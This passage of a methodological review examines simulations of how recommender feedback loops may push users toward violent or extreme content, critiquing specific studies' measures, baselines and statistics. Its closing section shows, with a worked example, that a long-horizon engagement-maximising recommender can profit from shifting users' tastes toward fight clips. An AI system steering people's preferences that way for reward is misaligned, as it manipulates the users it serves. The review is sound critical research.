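At the start, seeing problematic items does little to make users like them. For the user with 0.15 on every feature, at β = 1 and a prevalence of 1%, only about 2% of the growth in the user vector in the first step comes from problematic items, because they score about 2 and the drift function is almost zero there. About 22% comes from ordinary items the user likes and 76% from ordinary items the user dislikes.

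As in the one-feature example, disliking ordinary items has this effect because problematic and ordinary items are at opposite ends of every feature in the catalogue. The prevalence result is therefore weaker evidence about problematic content than it looks.

Kalimeris and colleagues also tracked the ordinary items closest to the user's starting taste. They call these items a "bridge" by which recommendations reach the problematic ones, and suggest that borderline videos on a real platform could likewise introduce people to worse material. The idea is plausible, but showing that a share of recommendations passes through intermediate items doesn't establish it. Suppose a catalogue has 90 ordinary clips at 0 on the violence scale, nine borderline clips at 0.5 and one street fight at 1, with β = 2.

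| User's taste for violence | Ordinary | Borderline | Street fight | Street fight, if borderline clips are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 27% | 13% | 18% |
| 2.25 | 34% | 32% | 34% | 50% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% | 82% |

The borderline clips have no influence on the user here, because the taste values in the table are set by hand. Their share still rises and then falls as the street fight takes over, just as it would if they were a bridge to the street fight. At any taste above zero, removing them raises the street fight's share, because it has less competition.

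Borderline clips would be a causal bridge if reactions to them made the user's taste grow faster. To test this, a researcher could run the loop twice from the same starting users, once with the borderline clips and once with ordinary clips in their place, and compare the growth in taste. Kalimeris and colleagues do not report such a test. Movement can also stall at borderline content, as in their two-feature example at β = 0.5.

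### Noisy updates and larger models

Kalimeris and colleagues ran a version that imitates learning from individual likes and skips. The user responds to 30 items per step, and the recommender averages the 30 corrections. On the synthetic catalogues, they ran each of 20 starting tastes 15 times. The user vector still grew in all cases, and the predicted chances of a like still moved apart. But the narrowing of recommendations was less evident, and its standard deviations were very large.

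They take the large deviations to mean that the recommender's path is very sensitive to the user's starting taste. The 300 runs, 15 from each of 20 starting tastes, could test this. Runs with the same starting taste differ by chance, so comparing the average for each starting taste would mostly show the effect of taste. The published plots combine both sources of variation, so the spread could be mainly due to chance.

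The weaker narrowing may be due mostly to the smaller learning rate rather than to noise. These runs used a rate of 0.1 instead of 1 but the same number of steps, so each step moved the estimate about a tenth as far on average, and 200 noisy steps moved it roughly as far as 20 steps of the main runs. Either 2,000 noisy steps or a run with averaged updates at a rate of 0.1 would distinguish the two explanations. Until someone runs one of these tests, the noisy runs are poor evidence that randomness protects users, and it remains uncertain how strongly a feed would narrow under realistic updates.

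In the runs with different numbers of features, the user vector grew somewhat faster in larger models when the catalogue was not heavily skewed in one direction. In the mixture, the vector barely moved in larger models, which Kalimeris and colleagues attribute to the early concentration on problematic items.

The drift function is again the more likely reason the growth stops. Concentration alone would not stop it, since a user who saw only items with a score of 0.84 would change quickly. With 60 features and a user at 0.15 on each, a typical problematic item scores about 8, where the drift function is practically zero. The user vector then barely changes, even though 99% of recommendations are problematic.

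### Plotting exposure, engagement and taste

Jiang and colleagues plot users' interest in each item next to how often the recommender serves it. Interest drifts even under their random recommender, which a plot of exposure alone would not show. Without the exposure plot, readers might wrongly attribute that drift to personalisation.

Engagement also needs its own curve. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulates coordinated accounts that try to push chosen items into other people's recommendations. It reports those items' share of recommendations separately from their share of engagement, which distinguishes wide exposure that few people respond to from narrow exposure that draws a strong response. It treats exposure as the main result because exposure comes directly from the recommended lists, while engagement also depends on the invented rules for how users respond.

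A useful set of plots for problematic content would show four curves: the problematic share of recommendations, likes for problematic items per 100 recommendations, the true chance of liking a fixed set of problematic test items, and the recommender's prediction for the same set. Kalimeris and colleagues don't plot an equivalent of the likes per 100 recommendations, although it could be calculated from their model.

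Each curve should also show how users differ. If half the users end with 95% problematic recommendations and half with 5%, the mean is 50%, although no user is near that figure. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz (2023) object to judging recommenders by averages for this reason, writing in *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* that "there is no such thing as an 'average user'". Individual curves for a sample of users, or the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, would show the split, which a standard deviation of 45 points would only suggest.

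A narrow confidence interval does not rule out such a split. *When Algorithms Mirror Minds* (Tang, Huang and Sang, 2025) reports narrow intervals across repeated runs of a related model on ratings from 7,375 users of the review site Ciao. But an average over that many users varies little between runs, even when the users differ widely. If individual shares had a standard deviation of 50 percentage points and users were independent, the mean would still vary by only about 0.6 points between runs.

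### Varying the settings

Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish randomness in an experiment from uncertainty about whether the researcher chose the right settings. More repetitions reduce the error from randomness but not the uncertainty about the settings, so a simulation also needs to be run across a range of β and γ values.

Two values of each parameter are too few, because a parameter's effect can change direction as it increases. Tang and colleagues varied the recommender's sharpness separately from users' confirmation bias, which in their model makes people respond more positively to content they agree with and more negatively to the rest. At every level of sharpness, the recommended categories became less varied over time. But as sharpness increased, the final distance between the tastes of socially connected users first shrank and then grew. Comparing only low and moderate sharpness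 would therefore suggest that greater sharpness makes friends more alike, while comparing only moderate and high sharpness would suggest the opposite.

The settings may also interact. Kalimeris and colleagues changed β and γ one at a time, which is reasonable in their model because γ only changes the speed. With anchored users, γ affects where tastes settle and β affects which items pull on them, so all 16 combinations of β and γ would be worth running. Every combination should use the same starting users and, where possible, the same random draws, as in Li and colleagues' paired runs, which use ten random seeds. Otherwise, with only ten users per setting and large differences between them, a gap between two curves may just mean that one group started with stronger tastes.

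### Steps and days

The 200 steps in the synthetic runs have no fixed duration. They could represent an evening of short videos if each step is one clip, or more than six months if each step is a nightly recommender update. Because γ and the learning rate set the speed, a researcher can make the same curve take 20 steps or 2,000 without changing anything else about the user.

T-RECS, the simulation package by Lucherini and colleagues, skips any step in which no user interacts with an item, so its steps can represent unequal periods of time. *Mechanistic interplay between information spreading and opinion polarization* (2024) treats the period a simulation represents as depending on both the number of iterations and the size of each change in opinion, and fits these two values to data.

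Giving each step a date doesn't establish how fast drift would happen either. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (2025) compares 50 simulated steps with the first 50 days of the social network Bluesky. Content began diverse and then consolidated in both, but the timing differed. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* has better grounds for dating its steps, because each one matches a day in the original data and each simulated user makes as many choices as the real person made that day. This sets the amount of daily activity, but not how much each choice changes a person's taste, which has to come from another source. Without a measurement of that rate, a simulation can show that one setting produces faster drift than another, but not whether the drift would take a week or ten years.

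## Separating the recommender's effect from the user's own taste

Even when the time scale is right, a rise in problematic viewing may come from the user's own changing taste rather than the recommender. Suppose graphic fights make up 10% of a simulated user's viewing in January and 30% in December. To measure the recommender's effect, the researcher has to run the same user through the same year without recommendations. If fights reach 25% in that run, the recommender accounts for only 5 of the 20 extra percentage points. If they reach 40%, the recommender slowed the rise.

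If tastes can drift, the comparison needs four runs, one for each combination of recommender on or off and drift on or off. These invented figures show what share of a user's viewing is problematic at the end of each run.

| | Fixed taste | Drifting taste |
|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 10% | 14% |
| Recommender | 22% | 41% |

With fixed taste, the recommender adds 12 percentage points by learning what the user already liked. Without the recommender, drift in taste adds 4 points. If the two effects added together, the last run would end at 26%, and if they multiplied the odds, it would end at 29%. It ends at 41%, and the excess is preference amplification, which occurs only because drift and learning reinforce each other.

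In the Kalimeris model, a run without the recommender has no meaning until the user gets a taste separate from the recommender's estimate.

### What users would choose on their own

Simulating users without a recommender requires a rule for how they choose items on their own. *To Recommend or Not?* (Chang and Ugander, 2021) provides a rule for this organic choice that other researchers have borrowed. Users know their own tastes but see each item's features with some error, and they prefer items that seem close to those tastes. The recommender has the same error structure and choice logic, so the two processes differ only in who does the matching and what information is used. Chang and Ugander assume that users take whatever the recommender picks, rather than modeling their reactions to recommendations.

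Users in this model can also allow for their own errors by assuming that items are closer to the catalogue average than they look. For example, a clip might look like 0.8 on the violence scale in a catalogue that averages 0.1. A user who gives a weight of 0.4 to what they see and 0.6 to the average would estimate the clip's violence as 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38.

The recommender's effect looks larger when simulated users can find less on their own. A user who knows the whole catalogue will find every clip of a fight. One who browses 50 clips at random, when 1% of clips show fights, has a 61% chance of seeing none. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to how people would use a platform without recommendations, so it is worth simulating both to check whether the recommender's effect keeps the same sign, even if its size changes.

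A random recommender is a useful extra control because it still shows users a short list but doesn't personalise it. In Li and colleagues' simulations of coordinated accounts, random recommendation gave the promoted items almost no advantage over a run without the accounts. Recommending by popularity on the Last.fm data raised the promoted items' share of recommendations by 47 percentage points. Li and colleagues kept these items in the catalogue in the runs with and without the coordinated accounts. Studies of problematic content should do the same, since comparing against a baseline without the problematic items would combine the effect of adding them to the catalogue with the effect of recommending them.

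### Giving both runs the same luck

The two runs will also differ by chance. A user may click on a fight in one run and scroll past it in the other, and the recommender then learns different things about them. Pairing removes much of this noise by using the same random numbers in both runs.

Suppose a user has a 16% chance of watching a fight without the recommender and a 27% chance with it. The program simulates each case by drawing a random number between 0 and 1, and the user watches if the number is below the chance. If the runs with and without the recommender use the same number, the user watches in both when it is below 0.16, and only with the recommender when it is between 0.16 and 0.27. The recommender therefore causes a view in 11% of cases and never prevents one. If each run draws its own number, the recommender appears to cause a view in 23% of cases and prevent one in 12%. The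 average effect is still 11 percentage points, but the comparison no longer shows which users were affected.

Pairing also makes the average more precise. For M pairs of runs, the variance of the average difference is

(variance with the recommender + variance without it − 2 × their covariance) / M.

If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points, the variance of the difference between two independent runs is 128. If the results of paired runs have a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 12.8, so ten such pairs are as informative as a hundred independent ones. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024) reports savings of more than tenfold in some of its disease simulations.

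The usual way to compare runs with and without the recommender is to start both from the same seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws. This works only until one run uses a draw that the other doesn't. The run with the recommender may use a random number to pick an item for the list, and from then on every user gets numbers that went to a different user in the other run. Klein and colleagues point out that the resulting noise can make a purely beneficial vaccine seem to increase disease. In the same way, removing violent clips could seem to increase violent viewing.

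The remedy is to attach each random number to an event instead of a place in the sequence. Klein and colleagues give every kind of decision its own stream of numbers, reset the streams to a known position at each time step, and give each simulated person a fixed slot in them. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) go further in *Realizing Common Random Numbers* by calculating each number directly from the seed and a label for the event. In a recommender simulation, the label could be "user 12, step 40, reaction to clip 803". That user then gets the same number for that event in both runs, whatever else has happened.

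Choices need extra care because the user picks from the whole catalogue in one run and from a short list in the other. One solution is to draw a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 for each combination of user, step and item, and use it in both runs. The user takes the item with the highest total of −ln(−ln U) plus the logarithm of the item's weight. This selects each item with a probability proportional to its weight, and if the user's pick from the whole catalogue is also on the short list, they pick it in both runs.

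Buffalo and colleagues suggest a placebo test to find misaligned draws. In their example, a vaccine with no effect should leave an epidemic unchanged. The equivalent here is a recommender whose lists every user ignores. If what users watch differs from the run without a recommender, the draws are misaligned, although a perfect match does not prove that they are aligned everywhere.

Pairing helps less as a run goes on. A single extra click can change what similar users see. These real effects make the two populations increasingly different, and many events in one run have no counterpart in the other. Unpaired runs still give the right average if there are enough of them.

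### A study with resistance, inertia and a half-harmful catalogue

In *Algorithmic Drift*, Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues (2024) compare a recommender with Chang and Ugander's organic model when some content is harmful. They generate 2,000 users, each with a history of at least 20 items, and a catalogue of items, half of them harmful. They call users non-radicalised if up to 20% of their history is harmful, radicalised if at least 80% is, and semi-radicalised if the share is in between. "Mixed" is a better name for the middle group because the simulation doesn't model belief.

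The recommender is RecVAE, a neural network that compresses a user's history and predicts which other items fit it. Coppolillo and colleagues train it once, then update each user's history after every choice without retraining the network. Each trial lasts 100 steps, and a user cannot choose the same item twice within a trial. They run 50 trials, all starting from the original histories, which gives a range of possible paths for each user.

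Three probabilities determine how users choose. *Resistance* is the chance that the user ignores the recommended list and picks from the whole catalogue. When they pick from the catalogue, *randomness* is the chance that the pick is completely random; otherwise it follows the user's taste. When they use the list, *inertia* is the chance that they pick according to the recommender's scores instead of their own taste. The following cases combine the lowest and highest tested values of resistance and inertia, with randomness at zero.

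| Resistance | Inertia | Own taste, whole catalogue | Own taste, from the list | Recommender's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 10% | 45% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Drift was weakest in the top row and strongest in the bottom row, as expected. But even the most independent users took 90% of their items from the list, so the study doesn't show how much drift to expect among people who find half of what they watch through search or subscriptions.

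Drift depended heavily on the make-up of the population. It was strongest with 90% mixed users and 5% in each of the other groups, weaker with 60% mixed users, and nearly absent with equal thirds, where results with the recommender resembled the organic ones. Coppolillo and colleagues expected this, because a recommender that learns from similar users can connect someone with a neutral history to harmful items through mixed users, who like both kinds of item.

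A different explanation is that the recommender serves minority groups of users badly. When 90% of the training data come from mixed users, it may predict mixed consumption for everybody. Radicalised users also drifted from their starting point when there were more mixed users, which by the study's definition means they moved towards neutral content. This looks more like convergence on the majority than radicalisation. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher could replace the mixed users with radicalised ones, leaving the non-radicalised users as a 5% minority with no mixed users to act as a bridge. If the non-radicalised users' consumption still became more harmful, the bridge would not be necessary for that change.

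A random recommender would also have been a useful baseline. With half the catalogue harmful, adding 100 random picks to a user's history would raise its harmful share from 10% (2 of 20 items) to about 43% (52 of 120). Part of the drift towards harmful content could therefore come from recommendations that fit the user poorly.

#### The two measures of drift

Delta Target Consumption is the harmful share of the user's old and new items together, minus the harmful share of the old ones. Suppose a user with 2 harmful items out of 20 chooses 100 more, of which 30 are harmful. The combined share is 32/120, or 26.7%, so the measure is +16.7 points. If a user with 20 harmful items out of 200 makes the same choices, the combined share is 50/300, or 16.7%, and the measure is +6.7 points. Comparing users with different amounts of history can therefore be misleading.

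The measure also counts distinct items, and the paper defines the new items as everything the user chose at least once during the simulation. If a user picks the same 99 neutral items in each of the 50 trials, plus a different harmful item each time, only 1% of their choices are harmful, but the pooled set has 50 harmful items out of 149, or 34%. Calculating the share within each trial and averaging over trials would avoid this.

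The Algorithmic Drift Score uses the order of choices. From all the trials, Coppolillo and colleagues build a network for each user that records how often one item followed another, and they imagine a random walk through it. Let *a* be the chance that a walk starting on a harmful item ends on a harmful one, and *b* the chance that a walk starting on a neutral item does. The score is

ab − (1 − a)(1 − b).

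If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.2, the score is 0.12 − 0.32 = −0.20. If the recommender raises *a* to 0.8 and *b* to 0.5, the score becomes 0.40 − 0.10 = +0.30. The score ranges from −1, when every walk ends on neutral content, to +1, when every walk ends on harmful content.

The formula simplifies to a + b − 1, so very different users can get the same score. Someone who never leaves harmful content but never moves to it from neutral content has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, and scores zero. Someone who moves between the two at random also scores zero. Reporting *a* and *b* separately would show whether people are entering harmful content more easily or having more trouble leaving it.

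A user's drift is the difference between their drift score with the recommender and their score in the organic run. The drift score alone does not measure change, despite its name. A user who starts with only neutral content has a score of −1, so a later score of zero means their preferences have moved a long way. Coppolillo and colleagues say that zero means preferences have not changed, which is true of Delta Target Consumption but not of the drift score.

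When Coppolillo and colleagues raised randomness from 0 to 0.1, Delta Target Consumption changed slightly and the drift score did not, which they take as a sign that stray clicks don't affect the drift score. But resistance was 0.1 in these runs, so at most 1% of choices were random, or about one per trial, which left very little for the drift score to detect. Pooled over 50 trials, though, those choices could add about 25 harmful items to a user's set, which may be why Delta Target Consumption changed.

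#### Fixed tastes and a reversed formula

Users' underlying tastes never change in this study, although the paper describes its subject as drift in preferences. A user can end up watching far more harmful content, but if the recommender were removed, they would choose their next item according to the same taste they started with. The results are therefore about drift in consumption, and belong in the "fixed taste" column of the table of four runs.

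The formula for organic choice appears to be reversed. It takes the distance between a user's taste and an item, subtracts the smallest distance on the recommended list, and divides by the range of distances. Items at distances 1, 2 and 4 therefore score 0, 1/3 and 1. Scaling these scores to add up to 100% gives the closest item a 0% chance of being chosen, the next 25% and the furthest 75%. Subtracting each score from 1 before scaling would give sensible chances of 60%, 40% and 0%.

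The printed formula also uses distances on the recommended list when the user chooses from the whole catalogue, so an item closer than anything on the list gets a negative probability. The paper's other results suggest a misprint rather than a fault in the simulation. If the simulation had used a reversed rule, users with neutral histories would have chosen mostly harmful items in the organic run, and it would be odd to describe results that match that run as showing almost no drift. Still, anyone reusing the framework should confirm the rule's direction in the released code, because it governs both the organic baseline and every taste-based choice from the list. A quick check is to give one user a catalogue of three items and see which item the user chooses most often.

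### Extreme items that users are shown but don't choose

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues use a simpler baseline, the share of a user's viewing that each topic would get if the user chose from all 600 items in proportion to their taste for each one. They call this share relative utility, and they say a recommender amplifies a topic only if the topic's actual share is higher. Their published settings imply these baselines for three of the 600 users, ordered from most left-leaning to most right-leaning.

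| | Far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the catalogue | 12.5% | 20.8% | 33.3% | 20.8% | 12.5% |
| User in the middle | 0.01% | 11% | 79% | 11% | 0.01% |
| User nine-tenths of the way right | 0% | 0% | 26% | 49% | 25% |
| Most right-leaning user | 0% | 0% | 4% | 37% | 59% |

The recommender finds the 10 people whose histories are most like the user's and shows 20 items that those people have consumed but the user hasn't. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues first let every user build a history, averaging about 60 choices. They then replace one user's history with a single item and follow what happens next.

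In the run with random clicking, the far-right share of recommendations began at about 13%, almost exactly the topic's share of the catalogue, so the recommender had barely begun to favour it. The share later reached 17%, which is amplification compared with the catalogue but well below the 25% or more that a strongly right-leaning user would choose unaided. Both comparisons are correct, but if a study reports only one, that choice determines whether the far-right share looks high or low.

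The recommender probably favours extreme items because a small group of enthusiasts all choose from the same 75 far-right items. Their histories overlap heavily, so a couple of far-right clicks make a random clicker resemble them. Ordinary users rarely make those clicks. The user in the middle has about 3,000 times as much taste for a centre item as for a far-right one, so even if the list were half far-right and half centre items, they would pick a far-right item only about once in 3,000 choices. Each centre item they choose makes them look less like the enthusiasts, and the recommender moves away from the extremes.

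This is how automated audits, which follow recommendations blindly, can find that a recommender favours extreme content while records of real viewing show little sign that the recommender drives consumption of it. In the simulation with taste-driven choices, users consumed less far-left and far-right content on average than they would have without the recommender. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that people who want more of this content then get it from subscriptions or other websites.

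Part of this shortfall may arise because users with the recommender can't choose an item twice, while users in the baseline can. Under the no-repeat rule, the most right-leaning user's far-right share would fall from 59% to about 56% after 20 organic choices and 50% after 60, because their favourites run out. The effect is small over 20 steps, but applying the rule to both runs would easily remove it.

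Whether the explanation applies to other problematic content depends on how popular that content is. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues stress that the result comes from far-right items being niche, not from their politics, and that the same might happen with harmless niche videos about Japanese carpentry. Near-nudity and violent stunts are hardly niche, and many users with no strong interest in them would probably click on them in a list. The recommender would then probably show more of them. The model also keeps tastes fixed, so it cannot be used to test whether seeing far-right items makes the user in the middle less indifferent to them.

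### Test users with known tastes

Simulated users can be informative even when they are unrealistic, because a researcher who knows their tastes exactly can compare what they want with what the recommender provides. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (Yao, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) uses several simple types. One always takes the top recommendation, another picks at random, and others prefer or avoid items with a chosen attribute to a set degree. The attribute in the experiments is popularity, but it could just as easily be violence.

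Simulated users who pick at random are especially useful because their own taste can't explain a trend. On MovieLens 1M, with 3,952 films, a matrix factorization recommender at first gave these users films much more popular than those in their histories. Over the next 150 steps, the films became steadily less popular for almost every user. Measuring only the first list would have missed this decline. Some of the decline may be another result of the no-repeat rule, which Yao and colleagues also use, since a recommender that starts with the most popular films has to move on to less popular ones.

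The simulated users could influence this recommender by rating films or clicking on them. Rating popular films up or down changed their recommendations more than clicking on popular films did. A simulation that lets users only click may therefore underestimate how well people can steer a recommender that also uses ratings.

Yao and colleagues then tested a large production recommender, a neural network that takes as input the sequence of items a person has consumed and chooses from millions. They started each user with one random item and measured item popularity as a percentile, so users choosing at random without a recommender would average about 50. With the recommender, users who clicked at random were at about 83 after 50 steps, and their starting item made almost no difference.

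| Popularity of the first item | Average percentile at the start | Average after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 14 | 82 |
| Second quarter | 37 | 82 |
| Third quarter | 63 | 83 |
| Top quarter | 88 | 84 |

Most of the change came with the first recommendation. After that, the average trend was slightly downward, but 41% of the random clickers had an upward trend, and for the top 5% it was steep enough to add more than 20 percentile points over 50 steps. These users all followed the same rule, so the differences between them came from their first item and chance. In a simulation of problematic content, a few such users could end up with very violent feeds without liking violence more than anyone else.

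The recommender sometimes moved users against their preference. After the first step, users who preferred popular items got gradually less popular ones, and users who avoided popular items got gradually more popular ones. The first shift isn't surprising, because a feed that already consists of the most popular items can only become less popular. A similar limit doesn't explain the second shift, because there were plenty of obscure items left to recommend. Users' preferences still had some influence, since those who wanted popular items ended with more of them than those who didn't, but the gap was narrower after 50 steps than at the start.

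The same test for violence would use a simulated user who always picks the least violent item on the list. If the feed still becomes more violent, neither a hidden taste for violence nor preference drift can explain it, because the researcher designed the user to have neither.

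## Choosing a recommender that retrains or plans ahead

A simulation's result also depends on how the recommender turns scores into a list, how often the platform retrains it on data it helped to create, and whether it is optimized for the next click or for clicks over the long term. Researchers have mostly tested how these choices affect the variety of what people buy and listen to, their political tastes, and abstract preferences. Few of the tests involve problematic content, so applying the results to it requires extra assumptions.

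### From scores to a list

The softmax in the Kalimeris model gives every item some chance of appearing, whereas many other simulations show only the few items with the highest scores. In the three-clip example, the softmax at β = 2 shows the street fight 16% of the time to the user at (1, 0.4), while a recommender that keeps only the top two clips never shows it. That recommender still shows the stunt compilation, and under the Kalimeris drift rule (γ = 0.5, learning rate 1) each showing raises the user's number for violence by about 0.08 on average. The user's affinity for fights therefore grows even though they are never shown one.

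Ranking only by relevance can produce narrow, self-reinforcing recommendations. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), a paper on feedback in recommenders, suggests adding variety to offset this. When the catalogue contains problematic items, variety would dilute a feed full of fights but also introduce fights to the user whose top-two list had none.

Ranking by popularity carries a different risk. In the film data of Kovacs and colleagues, a high proportion of the content warnings correlate with popularity, which helps explain why recommending the most popular films amplified content with warnings most. A recommender that steers everyone towards popular items would probably also amplify problematic content in any catalogue where that content is popular.

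### Retraining on data the recommender helped to create

Retraining fits the recommender to newer data, much of which is users' reactions to its own earlier lists. The effect depends on how much old data the platform keeps. Suppose fight videos make up 10% of what a user watches in an initial month without recommendations. After that, the user watches whatever the recommender shows, and it shows fight videos 1.2 times as often as they occur in its training data.

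| Training data each month | Fights as a share of viewing in month six |
|---|---|
| The initial month only (no retraining) | 12% |
| Everything so far | 16% |
| The latest four months | 17% |
| The latest month only | 30% |

The same small bias produces very different feeds, so a simulation report should give the training window as well as the retraining schedule.

Two studies from the same research group retrained recommenders monthly over two simulated years. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, used the purchases of 2,191 Amazon customers and trained on the latest four months of data. The 2026 follow-up, *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, added listening data from Last.fm. It trained on all the data during the first year, then on the latest twelve months plus the initial real data. Both studies varied the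 adoption rate, the chance that a user picks from a list of 20 recommended items instead of choosing alone.

Neither study varied how often the recommender retrains. Barlacchi and colleagues say that the frequency probably matters and leave it to future work. The results come from systems that retrain, so they don't show how much of the outcome retraining caused. Simulating the same users with a recommender that never retrains would show this.

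The main measure in both studies is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over items and approaches 1 when a few items get nearly all of them. In the 2025 study, moving from no adoption to full adoption lowered the average individual Gini by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender. Individuals' purchases therefore became more evenly spread on average, though light buyers' purchases hardly changed. Across the whole population, purchases became more concentrated under most recommenders. Both can happen because people can add new products to their baskets while all adding the same ones.

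The effect depended heavily on the recommender. LightGCN, which learns from the network of users and items, raised the overlap between users' purchases by up to 110%. NeuMF, a neural version of matrix factorization and the most accurate recommender in the study, lowered it by up to 33%. In the 2026 study, the recommender SpectralCF raised the collective Gini on Amazon from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. On Last.fm, the collective changes were much smaller, and the most popular music gained plays from existing listeners but almost no new listeners.

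The measure may also explain part of the narrowing over time that *The Diversity Paradox revisited* found at every adoption rate. The individual Gini counts only items the user has already consumed, and its definition implies that the counts accumulate. It can therefore rise even when the user's taste stays the same. For example, a user might buy coffee 60% of the time and each of four other products 10% of the time. After three purchases, the most likely outcome is two coffees and one other item, which gives a Gini of 0.17. After 100 purchases in the expected proportions, the Gini is 0.40. Calculating the measure on the same number of recent purchases each month would remove this effect.

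The runs with no adoption also contain feedback. When users choose alone, 40% of the items they consider are the most popular overall, 40% are the ones they have bought most themselves, and 20% are random items new to them. The simulation updates these sets every month, so past purchases reinforce themselves even without a recommender. The formula for choosing among the candidates uses popularity, rarity and chance, but not how well an item suits the user. Neither study measures harm, so someone adapting the framework to problematic content would have to add harm labels and an affinity for the labelled items.

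Retraining can also correct mistakes. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) separates several feedback loops that other work often combines. In its simulation, the population became polarised when recommendations changed users' opinions. When users' responses instead updated the system's record of their interests, the error in that record for one group shrank to about zero after 50,000 steps.

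*EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026) simulates an extreme version of the loop that leaves out the user's judgement. Recommenders built partly on language models retrain over five periods, and a mixing setting fixes the share of new data that consists of recommended items rather than people's real choices. The main runs set this share to 100%, so every recommendation counts as consumed, which Park and colleagues describe as a stress test. On MovieLens data, the distance between the average positions of two user groups grew from 3.73 to 9.29, while LightGCN showed much weaker separation or none.

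However, the study formed the groups by clustering users at the end of the run and then traced them backwards. Groups chosen because they are far apart at the end will tend to look closer together earlier, even if users have only moved at random. Distances also grow if all the user vectors get longer. The comparison with LightGCN helps, since LightGCN went through the same procedure, but clustering users at the start as well would be a stronger check. The study measures popularity and the separation between users, and it has no harm labels.

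Researchers should also test remedies over many rounds of retraining. According to the review *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), most methods for reducing bias have been tested over only one round of training and testing, and some that work at first fail after many rounds.

### Generative and traditional recommenders

A newer choice is whether the recommender scores items or generates them. A traditional sequential recommender turns the user's recent history into a vector and compares it with a vector for every item. A generative recommender gives each item a short code, such as 12-7-203, and recommends an item by producing its code one part at a time, much as a language model produces words. Roughly, the first part selects a broad group of items, and later parts narrow the group to one item.

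*Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation called RecLoop to compare two traditional recommenders, SASRec and Mamba4Rec, with two generative ones, TIGER and OneRec. The language model Qwen3-8B played the users, whose histories came from Amazon data on 4,905 people for office products and 19,412 for toys. In each of 15 cycles, every user received five recommendations and picked one, and the recommender then retrained.

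The measures cover the variety of categories on each user's list, the overlap between users' lists, the share of the catalogue that appears on the lists, and the concentration of exposure on a few items. Overlap is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two five-item lists score 0.11 if they share one item and 0.25 if they share two.

| Recommender | Type | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys | Gini of exposure, toys, first to last cycle |
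|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less prone to narrowing. The results for office products support this, since both generative systems ended with less overlap and lost category variety more slowly. The results for toys are less clear. OneRec finished with the most overlap of the four systems, and both generative systems ended with more concentrated exposure than either traditional one. Their exposure was also more concentrated at the start, so they look better if judged by the change over time and worse if judged by the final level.

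The generative recommenders also came to draw on fewer broad groups of items, which can be hard to see from the item lists. On office products, the ten most common first codes, which mark these groups, accounted for 27% of TIGER's recommendations in the first cycle and 87% in the last. The variety of first codes on each user's list fell by 54%, but the variety of last codes fell by only 13%, so TIGER was still varying the items within each group. If one first code covered most violent clips, a user could get a different clip every time and still be stuck in that group. A researcher could check for this before running the loop by measuring how problematic items are spread over the first codes.

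How the codes are made also affects variety. On office products, TIGER kept more variety when its codes came from product descriptions than when they came from earlier users' behaviour, which carries popularity into the codes. This pattern partly reversed for OneRec on toys. Larger versions of OneRec also kept more of the codes in use. By the last cycle on toys, the 3-billion-parameter version was using 129 of 256 first codes, compared with 63 for the 0.5-billion-parameter version.

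These results are about diversity in shopping and use no harm labels. Each configuration ran only once, so chance could account for some of the smaller gaps, and nobody calibrated the simulated users against real behaviour on these datasets. Users also had to choose one of the five items every time. If shown five violent clips, a user who disliked them all would still add one to their history, and the recommender would learn from it. A version for problematic content needs to let users choose nothing.

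### Why planning ahead can reward changing the user

The recommenders described so far try to predict what the user will respond to next. Others use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most total reward. If the reward is engagement and recommendations can change the user, the system can get more reward by making the user easier to engage.

Suppose a user likes 60% of comedy clips, however many they see. They like 30% of fight clips at first, but each one they see raises that by 5 percentage points, up to 90%. The table compares an all-comedy feed with an all-fight feed.

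| Number of clips | Expected likes, all comedy | Expected likes, all fights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 13 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 14.1 |
| 30 | 18.0 | 23.1 |

A recommender that maximises the next like always shows comedy, because the user likes 60% of comedy clips and, at first, only 30% of fight clips. One that maximises likes over 20 clips does better with fights. It gets fewer likes at first, but each fight makes the user more likely to like later ones, and after the thirteenth clip its total is ahead. The system can learn this without any concept of the user's taste, as long as it tries enough early fights, detects that later likes increase, and attributes some of the increase to the early fights.

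This happens only if recommendations change the user, the changed user brings more reward, and the recommender plans far enough ahead to count that reward. The researcher sets how far ahead it plans. With these numbers, a recommender that plans over 10 clips would not benefit from changing the user, but one that plans over 20 would. A negative result is therefore weak evidence unless the planning horizon is long compared with the time the user takes to drift.

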